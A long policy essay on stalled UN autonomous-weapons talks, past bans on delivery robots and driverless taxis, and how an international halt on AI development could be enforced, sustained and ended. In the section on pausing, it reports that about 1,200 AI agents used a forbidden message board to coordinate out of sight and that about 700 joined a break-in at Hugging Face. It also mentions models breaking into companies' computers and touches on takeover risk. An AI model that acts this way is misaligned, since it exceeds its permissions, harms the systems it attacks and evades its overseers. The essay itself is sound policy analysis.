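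The three years of talks ended in an argument over wording. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September that most countries at the meeting supported a draft, but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The American position had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States had formally asked at least six other governments to back it. The group did adopt a report, which gave diplomats something to build on because it included a definition of the weapons (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune).

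On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The CCW committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol.

The members of the convention considered this proposal in Geneva from 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed it early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, marking them as disputed. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions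 was gone.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward. Løvold, who plainly wanted a treaty, thinks its supporters will now have to seek one elsewhere.

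### Why some governments refused

*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States prefers guidelines and had proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia also wants the talks to take account of states' defence interests. India and Turkey support the American position. Campaigners cited in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) count 130 countries that want binding rules and only about a dozen that oppose them, but the opponents include some of the main producers of autonomous weapons.

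The legal argument is partly right. Armies may not attack civilians with any weapon, so it is already illegal to use a robot that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. But this law forbids certain attacks, not a kind of machine, so nobody has to stop building anything until an attack goes wrong. The Red Cross says existing law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His proposal would ban weapons for the same unpredictability that sceptics say must make a ban fail.

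The three governments are reluctant to give up technology that they have or expect to have soon. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) gives much the same account. None of the three bases its case on a ban being impossible to carry out.

Supporters could write their own treaty without the consensus rule, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. None of the United States, Russia and China has joined either treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and they might be as reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

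Heyns wrote in 2013 that no robot with full lethal autonomy was yet in service. But by November 2026, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute was citing press reports that Ukraine had seen early use of fully autonomous weapons.

### A weapon that changes with its software

Even if diplomats agreed to ban drones that choose their own targets, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. Such a drone can have the same camera, computer, motors and explosive as one that a soldier flies by radio. The only difference may be whether the program waits for the pilot's order, and after an inspection the owner can change that by cable or radio on thousands of drones in an afternoon.

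Heyns had already found examples of both parts of the problem. Taranis, a British prototype, could search for and identify an enemy by itself but could attack only with its commanders' permission. Samsung's guard robots on the border between North and South Korea had human operators but also an "automatic mode".

Armies have a strong reason to switch from piloted drones to autonomous ones, since an enemy can jam the radio link. When that happens, a drone that needs its pilot misses, while one that can finish the attack alone may still hit. An inspector who found a drone with no radio receiver would know that nobody could steer it, but a drone with a receiver might also attack without a pilot.

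*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggests checking attacks rather than machines. A weapon would record who had approved each attack and on what information, and its owner would keep the record secret but publish a digital fingerprint of it. If another government later challenged the attack, the owner could open the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would help an honest government clear its name, but a dishonest one could still deny that the attack was its own, which is easy when the drone was destroyed in the explosion.

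Even an accurate record might mean little. If 200 drones each propose a target within a minute, a single operator has 0.3 seconds for each decision. Heyns warned that a supervisor's power to override a robot could mean just as little, because the robot decides so fast and the supervisor may not be able to see what it based its decision on.

A data centre is easier to inspect than a robot because it stays in one place, and someone can cut off its power as a last resort. For robots, governments might do better to limit what inspectors can see, such as the number or range of armed drones, whether a person or software steers them. But that would also restrict remotely flown drones, and few armies would agree to it.

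### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

City and state governments have stopped civilian robots several times without much difficulty, because the robots work on public streets where anyone can see them.

| Order | What led to it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2017: no delivery robots on most pavements | Fears for pedestrians, especially old and disabled people | 20 months until the first permit | A permit scheme with strict limits |
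| Arizona, March 2018: no self-driving tests by Uber | A test car killed a woman in Tempe | Two months until Uber gave up there | Uber closed its Arizona operation |
| Toronto, December 2021: no delivery robots on pavements or cycle lanes | Fears for people with disabilities | No fixed term | Left open until the city considered a provincial trial |
| California, October 2023: no driverless cars from Cruise | A car dragged an injured pedestrian | Nearly 14 months | Cruise's owner abandoned the business |

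San Francisco came closest to stopping a technology within its borders. Norman Yee, a member of the city's legislature, wanted to ban delivery robots. The city instead allowed three robots per company and nine in total, on a few industrial streets with a person walking nearby. It did not issue a permit until August 2019. Manufacturers went on testing in other towns and on university campuses, where the robots became quite common.

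The Californian order followed an accident on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Officials said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the taxi dragged the woman. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. It never got the permits back, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business.

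One company's driverless taxi service ended after California suspended it following an accident, but its competitor Waymo kept operating on the same streets and by October 2024 was selling more than 150,000 rides a week. A regulator who suspends a single firm after an accident is punishing carelessness, and the firm's customers switch to another. To stop driverless taxis altogether, California would have had to suspend companies that had done nothing wrong.

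### Banning use or banning development

All four orders restricted where robots could operate, but none banned designing them, building them or training their control models. Even Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a human behind the wheel.

A ban on use can slow the development of robots more than that of chatbots. Companies need real streets to learn how their cars behave around cyclists, because simulation can only partly replace them. After the death in Tempe, Uber stopped its tests everywhere and did not put self-driving cars back on public roads until December, when it restarted in Pittsburgh with human drivers ready to take over. A national ban on road tests would delay driverless cars considerably, and the police could enforce it. Armed forces have their own test ranges, so compliance with the ban on testing that Heyns proposed would be much harder to check.

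In April 2018, China's delegates in Geneva said that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. They also defined such weapons very narrowly, as ones that nobody could stop once they had started, and few commanders would want weapons like that.

A ban on use alone leaves each army with the means to break it. An army could make its drones autonomous with a software update, leaving the other side almost no time to respond, so each side would have to rely on the threat of doing the same in return. Such threats have worked before. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas but let countries keep making it. In the Second World War the armies in Europe held large stocks but did not use them against each other in battle, largely because they feared retaliation. Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China used gas against opponents who could not retaliate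 with it. The threat would be weaker with drones, because an army whose radio links were already failing might gain more by switching to autonomy than it would lose when the enemy did the same.

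## How long could a halt last, and how would it end?

Supporters of a halt have asked for anything from six months to several decades. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could use controls on computing to keep anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He doubts the coalition could do this for decades, because too many people would be able to develop AI unsafely, a new leader might pull a country out, and nobody can reliably check research on algorithms. Even a halt of a few years would have to survive growing pressure to end it.

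### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right, many people who could have lived would die during a long halt, and their families would campaign to end it and attract public sympathy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2026 how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, if a safe version would greatly lengthen their lives. Carlsmith summarises his answer as a few years at most, even if the initial risk of dying from superintelligence is 99 per cent. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if that year's safety research lowers this risk by more than people's risk of dying during the year without the technology.

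Suppose that ending the halt at once would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of research cuts the risk to 36 per cent of what it was, as in Gan's calibration. The first year removes 12.8 percentage points, the second 4.6, the third 1.7, the fourth 0.6 and the fifth 0.2. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75 per cent a year, so a three-year wait would be best for people now alive. Bostrom's figure of 2.5 per cent would shorten that to two. Carlsmith also cares about future generations, who lose little from a delay unless something else destroys civilisation first. He puts the chance of that at 0.1 per cent a year, which would justify waiting five years.

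Slower research would justify a longer halt. If research removed only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people now alive should wait ten years. It would be hard to ask voters to wait that long while seeing little progress.

These sums assume that superintelligence would eliminate the other risks and that those risks stay constant in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks the danger of an engineered pandemic may rise during a halt as more people get access to capable models, which he considers a reason to pause earlier, if at all. Weaker AI could also reduce some of these risks. The essay Keep The Future Human argues that "Tool AI" could supply almost everything people want without human-level general intelligence. Carlsmith expects that people would have to give up more than the essay suggests.

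### Investors and workers

The stock market reacted to the suggestion of a slowdown on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Nvidia fell more than 3 per cent while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Investors had begun to separate companies that need continued AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Some thought guardrails could ultimately benefit the industry, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026).

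Chip makers would probably push harder than their customers to end a halt. But AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) attributes most of the stock market's gains over the previous year to optimism about AI, so a government might find a long halt hard to defend to people with pensions.

If building stopped, construction workers and chip technicians would lose jobs, but AI researchers could often keep theirs. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company that pauses should move its staff to products and alignment research. This would keep them from joining a rival, but it would also leave the company with a large staff who knew how to restart and might be impatient to.

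### Would unused chips cause a sudden jump?

If factories keep making chips while governments forbid large training runs, developers could use all the new chips at once when the halt ends. People call this a hardware overhang. In Gan's main example, the stock of computing power doubles every six months, so it would be 16 times as large after a two-year halt. A developer who used the same share as before could immediately train a model with 16 times as much computing power. Without a halt, developers would have reached that scale in steps, and researchers could have studied the models along the way.

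American television had something like an overhang. In September 1948 the government stopped licensing new stations while it sorted out interference between stations. It expected this to take about six months, but the freeze lasted until April 1952. Meanwhile factories kept making television sets, and the number in use rose from about a million to more than 15 million. Once licensing resumed, the number of stations more than tripled within two years. The opposite happened with cars after the government stopped civilian production in February 1942. Most 1946 models were 1942 designs with small changes, because manufacturers had spent the war making other things.

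AI would probably fall somewhere between the two. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train on them, but they would still need many to serve customers. A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that progress may partly catch up with its old trend after a pause, so that powerful AI arrives later but the most dangerous period is shorter. But chips alone wouldn't immediately produce a stronger model, because engineers would have to learn to run much larger training jobs, and some methods that work at one scale fail at a larger one.

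Governments could also let developers restart gradually. Finke, who assumes a treaty that limits the computing used in training, expects its members to raise the limit in a series of steps. Unused chips would then pose little danger while inspectors were still in place. They would be far more dangerous if the halt collapsed, because every government could use its whole stock at once and would fear that its rivals already were.

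If chip production stopped, the stock of chips would slowly shrink as they wore out. Developers could still make a jump with better software or by taking chips away from other work. Diverting chips could supply a lot of computing power, since about 100,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month and the world already has some 20 million frontier AI chips. A production halt would therefore limit the overhang without removing it. It would also slow a planned restart, because idle factories lose their skilled workers and suppliers. Governments could instead let factories make only enough chips to replace worn-out ones, which would keep the factories running at a much lower rate of production.

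### Pause to do what?

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found a message board they were not supposed to use and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). About 700 of them then took part in the attack.

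Patel replied that pausing immediately would increase the risk of an AI takeover. He thought a pause might be important later, but that its supporters needed to explain clearly what it would be for. He would support a pause that ensured that the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. He also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would accumulate during it.

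The purpose of a halt determines how long it lasts and what it must allow. If a government can use a halt only once, it will want to save it for when researchers have the most dangerous models to study and the most capable ones to help them. But nobody can be sure of recognising that moment, and an early halt might make a later one easier by leaving trained inspectors behind. It could also make a later one harder if people saw it achieve nothing.

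In *Paul Christiano*, a November episode of his podcast, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke for himself. Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal them and leave the laboratories unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Unlike most conditions for ending a halt, this one could be tested, by hiring burglars and hackers to try to break in. Better security would not make the models themselves safe, however, and Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

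Carlsmith would use a halt mainly for alignment research, much of it done by AI. Such a halt would have to leave researchers with capable models and a lot of computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour a much longer halt, would instead use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects biological methods of raising intelligence to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into computers might produce faster researchers, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

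Some opponents say that little safety research would get done during a halt, because it depends on building and releasing new models. Amodei made a similar point by comparing the 2023 models to bacteria, but the comparison is less convincing now that models can break into other companies' computers. Even *We're Not Ready*, an older essay, held that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models of its day. Researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from a fixed set of models, but the number of unexplained break-ins suggests that this is some way off.

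Engineers could meanwhile build the equipment that inspectors lack. The Oxford researchers expect this to take five years. Hospitals and banks could fix the software weaknesses that existing models can find, and courts could decide who pays when an agent does damage. If a government did none of this, it would have wasted the halt, and Patel's objection would be right.

### Could a halt become permanent?

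Some people fear that a halt would never end. In the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that only steadily improving chips and growing investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum, debt and market mood, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding for AI. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

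Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear that a halt would become permanent "kind of crazy". She argues that if AI is so valuable, people won't forget about it. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

History mostly supports Grace. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times within about a decade. Nuclear power is a better example for the other side, since American utilities ordered no new reactors for nearly 30 years after 1978. But other countries kept building them, and a reactor only makes electricity, which people can get in other ways. A government that believed superintelligence was safe, and that the first to build it would gain enormously, would be unlikely to wait for investors to regain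 confidence. Carlsmith thinks never building it would be a serious mistake, but expects the choice not to arise because some development will continue despite any halt.

A halt is also unlikely to cause both a full collapse in investment and a large overhang, because few new chips would pile up if investment collapsed.

### Who controls the controllers?

Carlsmith is more worried that a halt would put too much power in a few hands. This risk hardly arises when one company stops by itself, and he thinks it is manageable within a country. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aeroplane without owning an airline, and a regulator could similarly approve or forbid training runs without controlling any AI.

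There is no neutral regulator between countries. A company that wanted to resume training would have to explain its methods to an international body, and its government would expect some of the body's staff to pass them to a rival. Any leak would also help secret projects, which would shorten the halt. Governments could avoid this by merging their work into one project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. In either case, whoever enforced the halt might also own the most powerful AI. Carlsmith's main concern is a plan that relies on using AI to achieve military dominance, even by a democracy.

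A ban on research carries a further risk, because a state would need frightening powers of surveillance to be sure that nobody was working on algorithms. Supporters of a halt reply that countries control nuclear material without living under a world tyranny. That is true, and the comparison holds fairly well for a halt limited to big data centres, but much less well for a search for 16 hidden chips or a forbidden idea.

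Carlsmith points out that unrestrained development may also concentrate power in the company or country that wins. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date. The first two measures would make a halt safer without weakening it much. An expiry date would protect people from a permanent authority, but everyone would know when to start preparing to race again.

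He adds that a halt could backfire if democracies lost their lead to authoritarian states, or if clumsy rules turned people against all safety measures without making anyone safer. He thinks restraint is most likely to help during the first few years, when researchers can make the easiest discoveries, and he warns against demanding near-certainty before ending it.

### Conditions for ending it

Finke compares ways a treaty could relax its limit on training. He judges them partly by accuracy, meaning how well a condition for relaxing the limit tracks whether AI has become safe enough.

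| Condition for relaxing the limit | Who would judge | What could tempt a party to leave early or cheat | Finke's rating for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so every party must consent | All the governments, each with a veto | One stubborn member could block a restart forever | Medium |
| A fixed date | The calendar, then a vote on renewal | Each could prepare to restart first | Low |
| Extraordinary events | The government that wants to leave | It could invent an excuse | Low |
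| A scientific test of safety | A council of experts | A government may find the council too strict | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Courts or a body that records incidents | Members could hide incidents or stage them | Medium |
| A joint international project | The governments that would join it | A member could prefer to win alone | Medium |
| Conditions written later | A new organisation, with the parties' approval | A member could refuse every proposal | Not rated |

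A fixed end date is the simplest way to end a halt. Nobody can dispute when it arrives, and arms treaties have often used one. But developers who expected the treaty to lapse would spend the last year buying chips and planning training runs, and everyone with money at stake would lobby before the vote on renewal. The United States and Russia extended the New START treaty on nuclear weapons two days before it was due to expire in February 2021. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

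A scientific test for ending the halt would fit its purpose most closely, but someone has to design the test. Experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, though governments might disagree with them about how much risk to accept or care more about unemployment. A narrower test is easier to mark, but also easier to pass by luck. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, its members would have raised the limit for a system that could still be made to give harmful answers.

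Incident counts are even less informative, because a year with few incidents involving existing models would show little about stronger ones. A database that Finke cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people.

The joint project would let governments stop racing and decide together how much to spend on safety. Any country whose membership the treaty required could prolong the halt by refusing to join. The project might also become more powerful than its members, the same concern Carlsmith raised.

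Most arms treaties also let a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave a treaty on missile defences in 2002, as did North Korea to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's departure. Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because a country outside the treaty might catch up. He suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

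He recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This is sensible given how little anyone knows today, but a member that wanted to restart could reject every proposal until the time ran out. If the limit stayed in place until the members agreed, they would have more reason to compromise, but fewer of them might sign. Like the five-year pause in Plan A, his halt would also need cheaper monitoring or a limit on chips to last that long.

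### Would a slowdown last longer?

A slowdown should be easier to sustain than a halt. Patients would still get new treatments, investors would still expect returns, and fewer unused chips would be available for a restart. But nobody can say how fast development would have gone without the slowdown. After the leading companies endorsed pacing, rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that they kept releasing models that seemed to beat their previous ones. The companies could answer that they would otherwise have released even better models, and no outsider could prove them wrong.

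In his November essay, Amodei promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at improving future models. An auditor could check whether the company keeps this promise, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found it. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Over six generations of models, the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic could continue the research with older models.

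A limit on computing that rises each year can be stated exactly, but its effect on capability is uncertain because governments would not know how fast methods were improving. If the limit doubles every year while methods improve threefold, the largest permitted run becomes six times as effective each year. If methods improve tenfold, it becomes 20 times as effective. To hold capability roughly level, governments would have to cut the limit every year to a third of its size in the first case and a tenth in the second.

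Some proposals combine the two. *We’re Not Ready* would end a pause once developers could go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and start another before they went beyond that point. It says this series of pauses and small advances might take decades. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants an immediate pause on AI research and development to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown of many years. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. That pause would have a clear purpose and end, although American and Chinese officials might disagree about whether the talks had failed.
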